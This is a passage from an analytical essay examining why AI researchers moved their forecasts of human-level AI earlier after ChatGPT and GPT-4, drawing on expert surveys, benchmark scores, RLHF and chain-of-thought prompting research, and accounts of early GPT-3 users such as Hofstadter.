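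A respondent's probability estimate also doesn't necessarily show how worried they are. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates in different ways how likely AI was to cause such a disaster. Graduates who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower answers, and some answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Some AI researchers who wrote 5% may have meant only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace also checked whether AI safety enthusiasts had inflated the figure by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%.

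### When researchers began to want more safety research

Support for safety research rose a great deal, but too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted society to give this research "much more" priority went from 14% to 33%. By the time ChatGPT came out, about two thirds already wanted it to have more or much more priority, and after a year of publicity that share was only a point or two higher.

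Much of the rise may have come before GPT-3. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a separate survey from 2019, in which 68% of machine learning researchers wanted safety to have more priority than it had, as high a share as in 2022. However, the 2019 survey defined safety more loosely, as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would object to. AI Impacts asked about research aimed mainly at reducing risks, and listed long-term existential risks among its examples. Part of the apparent rise by 2019 may therefore come from the wording.

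In the same 2019 survey, the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, lower than in any of AI Impacts' surveys. The questions again differed, so this may not mean that researchers were less worried that year.

AI Impacts also shows respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about losing control of advanced AI. In 2022, 58% called the problem it describes very important or one of the most important in the field, and in 2023, 54% did. But only 27% of the 2022 respondents thought the problem more valuable to work on than others in AI, while 40% thought it less valuable, and the 2023 answers followed the same pattern.

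Most researchers accepted that Russell had found a real problem but preferred to work on something else, as Bengio had in 2019. Unlike Bengio, they mostly kept this position after moving their forecasts earlier.

### What researchers thought of the worried

Researchers who wanted to warn about AI risks had some reason to expect skepticism from their colleagues. AI Impacts asked researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In 2023, after Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other specialists had spoken out, 55% still did. The same respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of something like human extinction.

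In such a setting, people might keep their worries to themselves and wrongly conclude that almost nobody shared them. The specialists in natural language processing had similarly misjudged their colleagues, greatly overestimating how many believed in scaling.

Researchers also seem not to have noticed how much they disagreed about timelines. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". Yet when AI Impacts asked respondents how many years it would take until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, about one in seven said seven years or fewer, and as many said 50 or more. People who had often discussed timelines with colleagues would surely have known about this disagreement.

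The surveys also suggest that most researchers did not want the six-month pause in training the largest models that the open letter of March 2023 called for. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 39% wanted progress to be somewhat or much faster. Most researchers still expressed serious concern about several nearer dangers. Of those who rated a list of these, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

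### Forecasters outside the surveys

Most researchers spend little time forecasting. In 2023, only about 10% of respondents said the effects of machines smarter than people had been a particular interest of theirs. Many of the others may have worked out an answer while filling in the survey, so part of the change after ChatGPT may have come from people thinking seriously about the question for the first time.

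For comparison, Grace and colleagues list the year by which each of several forecasters thought human-level or similarly powerful AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Holden Karnofsky gave 2060 in 2021, and the researchers gave the same year in 2022. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI safety, gave 2040 in 2022. Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters, gave 2043 in 2023. On Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, the median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025.

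These forecasts were of slightly different things, so a gap of a few years between them means little. But Cotra's date was 20 years earlier than the one the researchers gave in the same year. This suggests that at least some people who had studied the question closely had moved to earlier dates before ChatGPT, ahead of the field. The researchers then moved most of the way towards those dates within 14 months.

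Forecasters sometimes rated the danger lower than researchers did. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked 88 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Both groups could see the same models, so what the models could do did not by itself determine either group's estimate.

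### Researchers' opinions since 2023

Forecasts kept moving earlier after 2023. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2024 and summed up their opinions in the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

A yearly survey cannot separate the effects of models released a few months apart, but a monthly one comes closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, and of the general public, on what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. If such a panel had been running in 2022, its organisers could have compared the answers from just before ChatGPT, just after it and just after GPT-4. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the panel's median expert expected AI to have become something like a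 "technology of the century" by 2040. That would mean enormous changes, though not necessarily machines that can do everything.

The largest change since 2023 may be in what researchers want to happen. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In an October 2023 survey, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. But if opinion has moved anything like that far, most researchers came to favour slowing down well after the letter that called for it.

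## How much of the capability was new

The surveys show that researchers brought their forecasts forward after 2022, but not whether the models had improved enough to justify the change. Test scores are better evidence on this, though they depend on how the testers prompted the model and exactly which model they used.

Model names make it harder to tell which abilities were new, because many researchers at the time used "GPT-3" for both the 2020 model and its successors. OpenAI sold the untuned 2020 model to programmers as "davinci". In 2022 it released code-davinci-002, trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of computer code, and then built text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the model behind ChatGPT on that base. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, describe this lineage and call everything from code-davinci-002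 onwards GPT-3.5. When Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave results for the largest "GPT-3" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for example, they had used text-davinci-002. Readers who took this label literally would have credited the 2020 model with abilities that it may not have had.

### Scores on four tests

Four tests are useful for comparing the models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects, on which guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. HumanEval asks for short Python programs. The Uniform Bar Exam is a licensing exam for lawyers that many US states use. AI models now score near the maximum on these tests, so the earlier scores matter only as a record of what researchers could have known at the time.

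Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the best published results of other models. The GSM8K scores for GPT-3 and PaLM come from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022).

| Test | GPT-3 (2020) | PaLM (April 2022) | GPT-3.5 (2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | – | 70.7% (U-PaLM, a later version) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
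| GSM8K | 33% after fine-tuning | 17.9% with ordinary examples, 56.9% with worked steps | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | – | 26.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Bar exam (out of 400) | – | – | 213 | 298 |

The dashes mark scores missing from these two papers. MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval appeared after OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, so the original model has no launch scores on them.

The scores in the GSM8K row come from different methods. GPT-3 scored 33% after researchers trained it on similar problems, and 55% when they added a verifier, a second program that picks the most promising of many attempted solutions. OpenAI included some of the test's practice problems in GPT-4's original training and used chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model examples with the working written out. OpenAI's report doesn't list this method beside GPT-3.5's score, but OpenAI probably used it there too, since text-davinci-002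 got only 15.6% with ordinary examples.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM have almost the same scores on MMLU and GSM8K. On three other tests in OpenAI's report, PaLM had the best few-shot score of any outside model. They tied at 85.2% on a test of school science, and PaLM led by 85.1% to 81.6% on a test of common sense and by 70.8 to 64.1 on one that combines reading with arithmetic. GPT-3.5 had a clear lead only in writing programs, where it solved nearly twice as many problems. So, apart from programming, researchers who read Google's results in April 2022 had already seen scores about as good as those of the models behind ChatGPT.

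GPT-4 was a real advance on both. It made fewer than half as many mistakes on MMLU as GPT-3.5, and its score was 11 points above the previous best by any method, 75.2%. Its lead on the other tests was smaller. CodeT, a method in which a model writes tests for its own programs and uses them to choose between solutions, had already brought GPT-3.5 to 65.8% on HumanEval, almost level with GPT-4's score on first attempts. Researchers at Google DeepMind had reached 87.3% on GSM8K with a model trained specially for it. These earlier results had needed a different elaborate system for each test, whereas GPT-4 did well on all of them with at most a few examples in the prompt.

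GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were also uneven on the exams OpenAI gave both models. On a biology olympiad paper, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th. In advanced school calculus, GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade and GPT-4 the second highest. But the two models got the same mark for the essays in a graduate admissions test and the same low grades in two English exams. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles, compared with 12 for GPT-3.5, but only 3 of 45 hard ones, compared with none. Researchers could therefore cite these results as evidence that GPT-4 was a breakthrough or that it still had basic weaknesses.

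### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-4 by reporting that the model had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the score but argued that the percentile was too high because of the group of people OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with.

The comparison used people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most candidates take it in July, and many of those who take it in February failed the first time. Repeat candidates score much lower than candidates in general, so a given score ranks higher among them. Compared with candidates in a recent July exam, GPT-4's score was at about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays, according to Tech Brew (2024). When Martínez compared it only with first-time candidates, the estimates fell to the 62nd percentile overall and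 the 42nd on the essays.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected this conclusion. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reports a separate result of theirs, in which GPT-4 scored 75%, compared with 68% for the average human candidate and 50% for GPT-3.5.

After Martínez's correction, GPT-4's performance looks more like that of an ordinary law graduate with weaker essays than that of an excellent one. The correction does not change GPT-4's 85-point gain over GPT-3.5 on the 400-point exam, and its score of 298 is still high enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. But researchers forming an opinion in March 2023 had read "top 10%", so some of them probably thought the result was stronger than it was.

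### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

Test scores measure what a model can do when experts prompt it, but they are a poor measure of how well it responds to ordinary requests, which InstructGPT's training was meant to improve.

After training GPT-3 to imitate contractors' answers, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, and the team knew which answer in each pair the contractor had preferred. Ouyang and colleagues used the pairs to train the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores is a prediction of which answer a person will prefer:

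P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The prediction is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. The team then used these scores for reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty if the model drifted far from the version that had learned by imitation. Without this penalty, a model can learn to produce odd text that happens to get a high score.

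Contractors compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had been through only the imitation step. By this measure, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the largest InstructGPT directly with GPT-3, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

This was a harsh comparison for GPT-3, because it received bare requests that it had no training to follow. So two members of the team each spent an hour competing to find the best introductory text to put before a request. With the winning text, GPT-3 lost 71% of the comparisons, which cut the odds against it from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. An hour of work on the prompt recovered a good part of what training had achieved, but by no means all of it.

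One of the team's examples shows what the contractors were reacting to. The prompt contained a short program and asked what the list called C was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options and picked none of them, while InstructGPT explained the list in two sentences, though not quite correctly. The team noted that GPT-3 answered this question about half the time, so a user who tried only once could easily have concluded that it did not understand programs.

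The preference for the small InstructGPT shows that training a model to follow requests can make it more useful than making it 100 times larger, but not that the small model was more capable. Kojima and colleagues tested text-babbage-001, which Wei and colleagues presume to be the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, on multi-step arithmetic problems. It got at most 4% right with any prompt, while the original GPT-3 got 44% right with the best prompt. The contractors had little chance to notice such a difference, because about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for a piece of writing or for ideas.

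InstructGPT's training made GPT-3 slightly worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the GPT-3.5 models on 21 sets of language problems. RLHF made text-davinci-003's answers sound more human, but the model was no better than text-davinci-002 at most tasks and worse at two. Without any examples, the untuned code-davinci-002 correctly judged whether a laptop reviewer liked a particular feature about 92% of the time, and the tuned models did so 82% to 89% of the time. Ye and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 cases, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

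OpenAI reached the same conclusion about GPT-4. The base model did as well on average as the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of the exams. So GPT-4's knowledge and exam skills came mainly from its original training, and RLHF mostly made them easier to use.

### Ability that a better prompt revealed

Tuning changes a model's parameters, so it cannot cleanly separate hidden abilities from new ones. Changing the prompt does not alter the parameters, so if a model fails a question with one prompt and answers it with another, it already had the ability.

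The best evidence of this kind comes from chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues asked a model how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. Their prompt began with an example problem and its answer, and the model answered 27. After they added the working to the example, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer.

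Writing out the steps helps because a language model continues from whatever text is already there, including text it wrote itself. For example, once it has written the intermediate result 3, it only has to add 6. To test other explanations, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it the same amount of extra computation, or explain its reasoning after the answer. Neither helped. The benefit also appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, so researchers who had only small models could not have discovered it.

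Kojima and colleagues then found that the examples were not necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then asked it for the final answer. This raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The exact words mattered. On MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing.

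Kojima and colleagues also ran the original GPT-3 on MultiArith, in the spring of 2022. Since its parameters had not changed since 2020, their results show what it could have done two years earlier. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved with four kinds of prompt:

| Model | Question only | Eight examples with answers | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples with steps |
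|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 (2020) | 3.3% | 8.1% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3 with tuning) | 8.0% | 14.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5 with tuning) | 17.7% | 33.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

A researcher who typed these problems into GPT-3 in 2020 would have seen it solve 3% of them. Few-shot prompting, the best method in OpenAI's paper, would have raised the score only to 8%. Yet the same model could solve 44% with the working written out.

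The table shows a total rise of about 90 percentage points, from 3.3% to 93.0%, but the newer model's share of it depends on which change comes first. Improving the prompt first adds 41 points, and then replacing the original GPT-3 with the newer model adds 49. Replacing the model first adds only 14 points, and then improving the prompt adds 75. There is no single correct split, because the newer model also gained more from the better prompt. A researcher who tried both models without the better prompt would have seen an improvement of only 14 points and missed most of what had changed.

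PaLM could also do more than ordinary prompts showed. It solved 17.9% of GSM8K with ordinary examples in the prompt and 56.9% when the examples included worked steps. Changing the prompt therefore added 39 points, slightly more than the 35 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kojima and colleagues got PaLM to 70.1% by using only the step-by-step sentence and taking the most common answer from 40 attempts, compared with the 57.1% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-3.5.

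Some users had found the trick much earlier. In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model got sums right more often when a character in the story worked through them one step at a time. One participant in a discussion of *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early forum post about such experiments, wrote that finding the right prompts was "not trivial" and added, "I almost quit several times". A user's guide, *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, gives an example in which GPT-3 marked the sentence "Some dogs are smaller than cats" as incorrect, but marked it as correct when the prompt asked for an analysis first.

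In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Andy Matuschak draws a lesson about safety from the fact that Wei and colleagues' paper came 19 months after GPT-3's. He concludes that a public model had turned out to be much more capable than anyone had thought. If so, companies may be unable to find out everything a model can do before they release it. Wei and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this, because the model they called "GPT-3" was the newer text-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues' test of the original model does support his conclusion, although the hidden ability was about half as large as the newer model's scores would suggest.

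Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. In one test, the model had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it. Kojima and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%, but guessing on a yes-or-no question gets about half right. When they changed the phrase that asked for the final answer, the score without step-by-step reasoning rose to 53.8%, so the low starting score came largely from how they had extracted the answers. On one of the two common-sense tests, step-by-step prompting lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

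### Old, hidden and new abilities

Some of the abilities people admired in ChatGPT were visible in 2020. GPT-3 could already translate, answer trivia questions and write a plausible news article. Ye and colleagues found that, without tuning or examples, GPT-3 could also judge whether a film review was favourable and work out whom a pronoun referred to. Even these abilities were easy to miss, because GPT-3 often gave no usable answer unless the prompt ended with a cue such as the word "Answer".

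Other abilities were present in 2020 but hard to bring out. GPT-3 could often do what a request asked, as the question about the list C shows, but it was unreliable unless the user put suitable text before the request. *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (rpglover64, 2023), a question on the forum LessWrong, asked what tuning changes. A reader called Jozdien replied that they thought GPT-3 could already follow instructions, but that this ability was "veiled" by an interface made for continuing any kind of text. The original model could also do some multi-step arithmetic that was hard to bring out, up to the 44% that Kojima and colleagues got from it.

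The rest was new. The clearest evidence comes from MultiArith, where text-davinci-002 solved 93% of the problems and the original GPT-3 solved 44% when given the same eight examples. Tuning is unlikely to be the cause. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by the same method but started from different base models. Text-davinci-001, which started from the 2020 GPT-3, solved 37%, less than the untuned original. The gain probably came from text-davinci-002's new base, code-davinci-002, which was trained on billions of lines of code. Programs are written as step-by-step procedures, so training on them could plausibly teach a model to reason in steps. But OpenAI has not described exactly how the two bases differ. Code-davinci-002 was also trained on more recent text, and other changes may have mattered.

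In an essay posted eleven days after ChatGPT came out, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) wrote that its abilities were far beyond what many specialists had expected from their impression of the "not-that-strong" original GPT-3. They did not think this impression was wrong. Many people who tried OPT, an open model from Meta roughly equivalent to the GPT-3 of 2020, in 2022 thought it was "just bad" next to text-davinci-002. Fu and colleagues thought the original GPT-3 looked weak but was the basis for the abilities that later training on code and human feedback made possible.

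"Unlocked" implies that training only elicited a capability the model already had. That fits the light tuning that produced InstructGPT, but not training on billions of lines of code. If such training counts as elicitation, so does almost any improvement, because every model builds on something earlier.

GPT-4 added more new ability. Its gains on MMLU and the bar exam came from pre-training, and no published prompt had got GPT-3.5 to similar scores on those tests. The most likely cause of the gains is more computing power, but this is hard to confirm because OpenAI has disclosed little about the training.

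### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as separate evidence

The scores are a good reason to judge ChatGPT and GPT-4 separately, although the two came out less than four months apart and people often talk about them as one event.

ChatGPT had little new ability compared with the models OpenAI already sold. Ye and colleagues found its model about as good as text-davinci-003 on most tasks and worse on three, perhaps because it was smaller. ChatGPT mainly reduced the skill users needed. When asked a plain arithmetic question, it would often write out its steps without being told to, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave a wrong answer straight away. People who had never heard of step-by-step prompting still benefited from it. This fits the view that ChatGPT let researchers see what existing models could do, if "existing" means models from early 2022. ChatGPT also had two years of new abilities that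 the GPT-3 of 2020 lacked.

GPT-4 fits the view that the models were new evidence, because it did much better on tests that do not depend on a chat window. It also weakened the argument against scaling that Bengio and Hu had drawn from a contest in which larger models did worse at many tasks. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was wise when luck has made the result misleading. OpenAI's models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. This result and GPT-4's mathematics scores are consistent with Bengio's impression that it had improved at deliberate reasoning.

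In everyday use, the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT may have seemed larger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI had people compare GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5's on more than 5,000 prompts from its users, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answers 70% of the time. In an earlier comparison, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The prompts and raters were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary users would notice a model starting to follow requests more than a large gain in knowledge and reasoning. This could explain why ChatGPT came as more of a shock than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was the larger advance.

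ChatGPT was a small technical step that drew enormous attention, which gives some support to the view that public attention made concern easier to voice. That explanation is less needed for changes of view after GPT-4, when researchers also had a good reason to change their minds.

How much a researcher should have learned also depended on what they already knew. Someone who had last looked closely at language models in 2020 found out about hidden abilities, two years of progress and GPT-4 within a few months, and could reasonably change their forecast a great deal. A researcher who had read the PaLM results and knew about step-by-step prompting should have learned little about AI's abilities from ChatGPT in December 2022, but much more from GPT-4 in March 2023.

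## Whether researchers with earlier access changed their minds earlier

A few researchers had been using GPT-3 since 2020, and some Google staff could use the company's unreleased models. If people changed their minds because they tried a model, these early users should have changed theirs well before ChatGPT came out. Some did change their minds early about what the models could do, but it is harder to find early users who also came to expect human-level AI to arrive sooner, or to fear it more.

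### Specialists who tried GPT-3 early

Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on problems his recent doctoral students had solved in their dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine that he could apparently reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. GPT-3 seemed to do many classic natural language processing tasks at the first attempt, including some he had studied throughout his career. He calls this a "career-existential crisis". He did not foresee ChatGPT, but says he was "prepared for it" because he had already gone through the same thing with GPT-3.

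His account is what one would expect if using a model changes people's minds. He was shocked two years before most of his colleagues, and he learned less from ChatGPT as a result. It also helped that he tried GPT-3 on the kind of task it did best. When given only a question, the 2020 version could judge film reviews but solved almost no multi-step arithmetic problems. Someone who studied reasoning could have spent just as long with GPT-3 and been unimpressed.

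Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, is a better test case because he expected GPT-3 to fail. Someone in his group had early access, and he planned to show that the model had merely memorised whatever impressed his colleagues. He tried his logic questions repeatedly before he admitted he was wrong.

Other early users were impressed but saw serious faults. Nazneen Rajani found that GPT-3 would answer no when she asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Yet she could teach it a new task in three or four lines of ordinary English, which she found "mind-boggling". Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, judged that about two thirds of GPT-3's common-sense knowledge was good, compared with almost none of GPT-2's.

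These researchers changed their minds about what a language model could do and what that meant for their own work. None of them told Quanta Magazine that GPT-3 had made them expect human-level AI sooner or worry about losing control of it. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Callison-Burch's university, was impressed by GPT-3 but still dismissed larger claims about AI. He remembers GPT-3 as a secret that amazed everyone he showed it to on his laptop. But when he read the 2022 survey of his field, with its statements about scaling and revolutionary change, he thought the people behind it sounded "like nutcases". Until ChatGPT came out, he brushed off those who believed that scaling would lead to general intelligence. He already knew how good GPT-3 was, so something else about ChatGPT must have changed his mind, such as the better model or everyone else's reaction.

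Sam Bowman, then at New York University, had changed his mind before GPT-3 and without a chatbot. He helped run a public ranking of models on language tests and often had to check the results that people submitted. He noticed that improvements increasingly came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most people assumed that models would not get much better than BERT, a Google model from 2018, without new breakthroughs. Bowman concluded that powerful general systems were coming and that the stakes would rise. Unlike most researchers, he saw nearly every result in the field as it arrived, but his case shows that test scores could be enough to change a researcher's mind. The forecasters who had moved their predictions to earlier dates by 2022 without using PaLM also show this.

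### Why few academics studied GPT-3

Anyone in a supported country could sign up for GPT-3 from November 2021, but academics had professional reasons not to spend much time on it. Bowman recalled that other researchers frowned on studies mainly about GPT-3 because it was a private product that people had to pay to use. Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey, remembered the term "API science" for research on a company's product whose results nobody else could properly reproduce. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, considered making another test for language models but stopped seeing the point. She said that finding out whether GPT-3 could produce certain strings of text was "product testing for free" and did not answer a question about machine learning.

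These objections were reasonable. Researchers did not know exactly what text GPT-3 was trained on, so they could not tell whether it had worked out an answer or had seen it before. OpenAI could also replace the model, and then nobody could repeat earlier experiments.

The objections also lasted beyond ChatGPT's release. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing between November 2022 and May 2023. Most doubted that experiments on models available only through a company's API were scientifically valid. One interviewee, who worked on such models in industry, compared them to the Large Hadron Collider because physicists also depend on a single machine that few could build.

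Several interviewees considered work on prompts low-status. One called it a pseudoscience, "just poking at the model". More generally, they respected researchers who found new directions more than those who applied the latest method to one task after another. A young academic who became very good at prompting GPT-3 in 2021 would therefore have learned a skill that many senior colleagues did not value, even though it was the skill that would have shown what GPT-3 could do.

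The 26 interviewees were mostly from North American institutions, all had published at least three papers, and some had recommended others for the study. The sample is therefore weak evidence about students or researchers in Asia. But Quanta Magazine's separate interviews show the same attitude.

The norm better explains why few people published on GPT-3 than why few people tried it. A researcher who thought GPT-3 unfit for science could still spend an afternoon asking it questions. But people learn most about a model by working with it for months, and academics had little reason to do that.

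The disapproval faded quickly after ChatGPT came out, although ChatGPT was just as private. A week after the release, people at one of the field's main conferences were asking whether that conference would be the last. Dugan recalled that a year later, its halls were full of work on prompting and testing language models. The scientific objections remained, but chatbots were getting so much attention that researchers could no longer practically ignore them. Public attention can therefore change what researchers choose to study as well as what they are willing to say. This differs from preference falsification because nobody had to hide an opinion.

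### Hofstadter's absurd questions

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, used GPT-3 before ChatGPT existed and was unconvinced. He and a colleague, David Bender, made up nonsensical questions for it. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in June 2022, includes some of the answers. One was that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Another was that Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on 13 October 2017.

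Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea. He thought most people overrated it because they asked easy questions whose answers were in its training text. He also thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to that.

A year later, Hofstadter sounded very different. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes an interview posted in June 2023 in which he said that his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He said that AI might soon be far more intelligent than people, perhaps in 5 years or perhaps in 20, and that he found this terrifying and thought about it every day.

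Perhaps Hofstadter prompted GPT-3 badly in 2022. GPT-3 continues the text it is given, and when every earlier question in that text has a straight answer, the likeliest continuation is another straight answer. A reader of *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added that each absurd answer becomes part of the text and makes more of them likely.

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, tested this idea in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2022). He put two of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 with a prompt that described it as a highly intelligent bot, and got nonsense similar to what Hofstadter had got. He then added to the prompt that the bot would reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. GPT-3 rejected the questions about the record for walking across the English Channel and a bridge's journey across Egypt, but still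 correctly answered that Barcelona hosted the 1992 Olympics. Sejnowski concluded that Hofstadter's questions may have revealed more about his prompting than about the model.

According to *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had already got GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to silly questions by adding an instruction and two examples to the prompt.

Ernest Davis, who had written the sceptical *GPT-3, Bloviator* with Gary Marcus, suspected that GPT-3 was rejecting unusual questions rather than meaningless ones. So Davis (2022) let it answer, say "I don't know", or reply "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. GPT-3 correctly rejected a question about the Prophet Amos's pet lobster, but it also rejected a sensible question with a simple answer, whether there are as many muses as planets. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.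 It answered seven questions, five of them correctly. Davis thought it did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

Readers of the LessWrong post got equally mixed results. In one test, GPT-3 labeled a question about the names of President Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. Another reader ran the same questions with settings that made the model generate 20 answers and keep the most likely one, and got much better results.

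One reader also defended Hofstadter's method. Suppose GPT-3 starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that a question is nonsense. Raising that to 80% takes evidence that is about 40,000 times more likely if the question is nonsense than if it is sensible. If the prompt warns that some questions will be nonsense, the starting probability may rise to one in three, and the evidence need only be 8 times more likely. A weak clue could then be enough, such as the words "transport" and "Egypt" rarely appearing together. Someone who really understands bridges and countries would notice the absurdity without a warning.

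ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without any special prompt, according to readers who returned to his post after the model's release. His results therefore reflected both poor prompting and a weaker model. The GPT-3 of 2022 could recognise some nonsense when warned about it, though not reliably, and ChatGPT could do so without a warning. Hofstadter's questions fairly tested how GPT-3 would behave if an ordinary user tried to trick it, but they were poor evidence for his stronger claim that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes".

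Other people looked at the same answers and drew the opposite conclusion. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed GPT-3 by email with Hofstadter, Davis, Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities, and the other four by its blunders. Access to the model could not settle the argument because they disagreed about whether to judge it by its best answers or its worst.

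Hofstadter attributed his change of mind to the speed of progress. He described computers going from beating chess champions to winning at Go, then translating, answering difficult questions and writing poetry. Each step undermined his old belief that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. He was also surprised that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. Earlier access alone had made him more dismissive, but he named ChatGPT and GPT-4 among the systems that troubled him, which supports the view that the newer models provided new evidence.

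The salience view also has some support. The person who posted the excerpts notes that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. People widely quoted his criticisms of GPT-3, but few heard about his fears, so he may have seemed to reverse his views partly because the public heard only his scepticism until 2023. He need not have been hiding anything, since he could consistently have thought that GPT-3 was hollow and feared what would come after it. He also kept some of his scepticism. In The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities.

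### Hinton at Google

Geoffrey Hinton was in a better position than almost anyone to change his mind early. He had worked at Google since 2013, including when it built PaLM, and unlike Bengio, he believed in scaling. But he dates his change of mind to early 2023.

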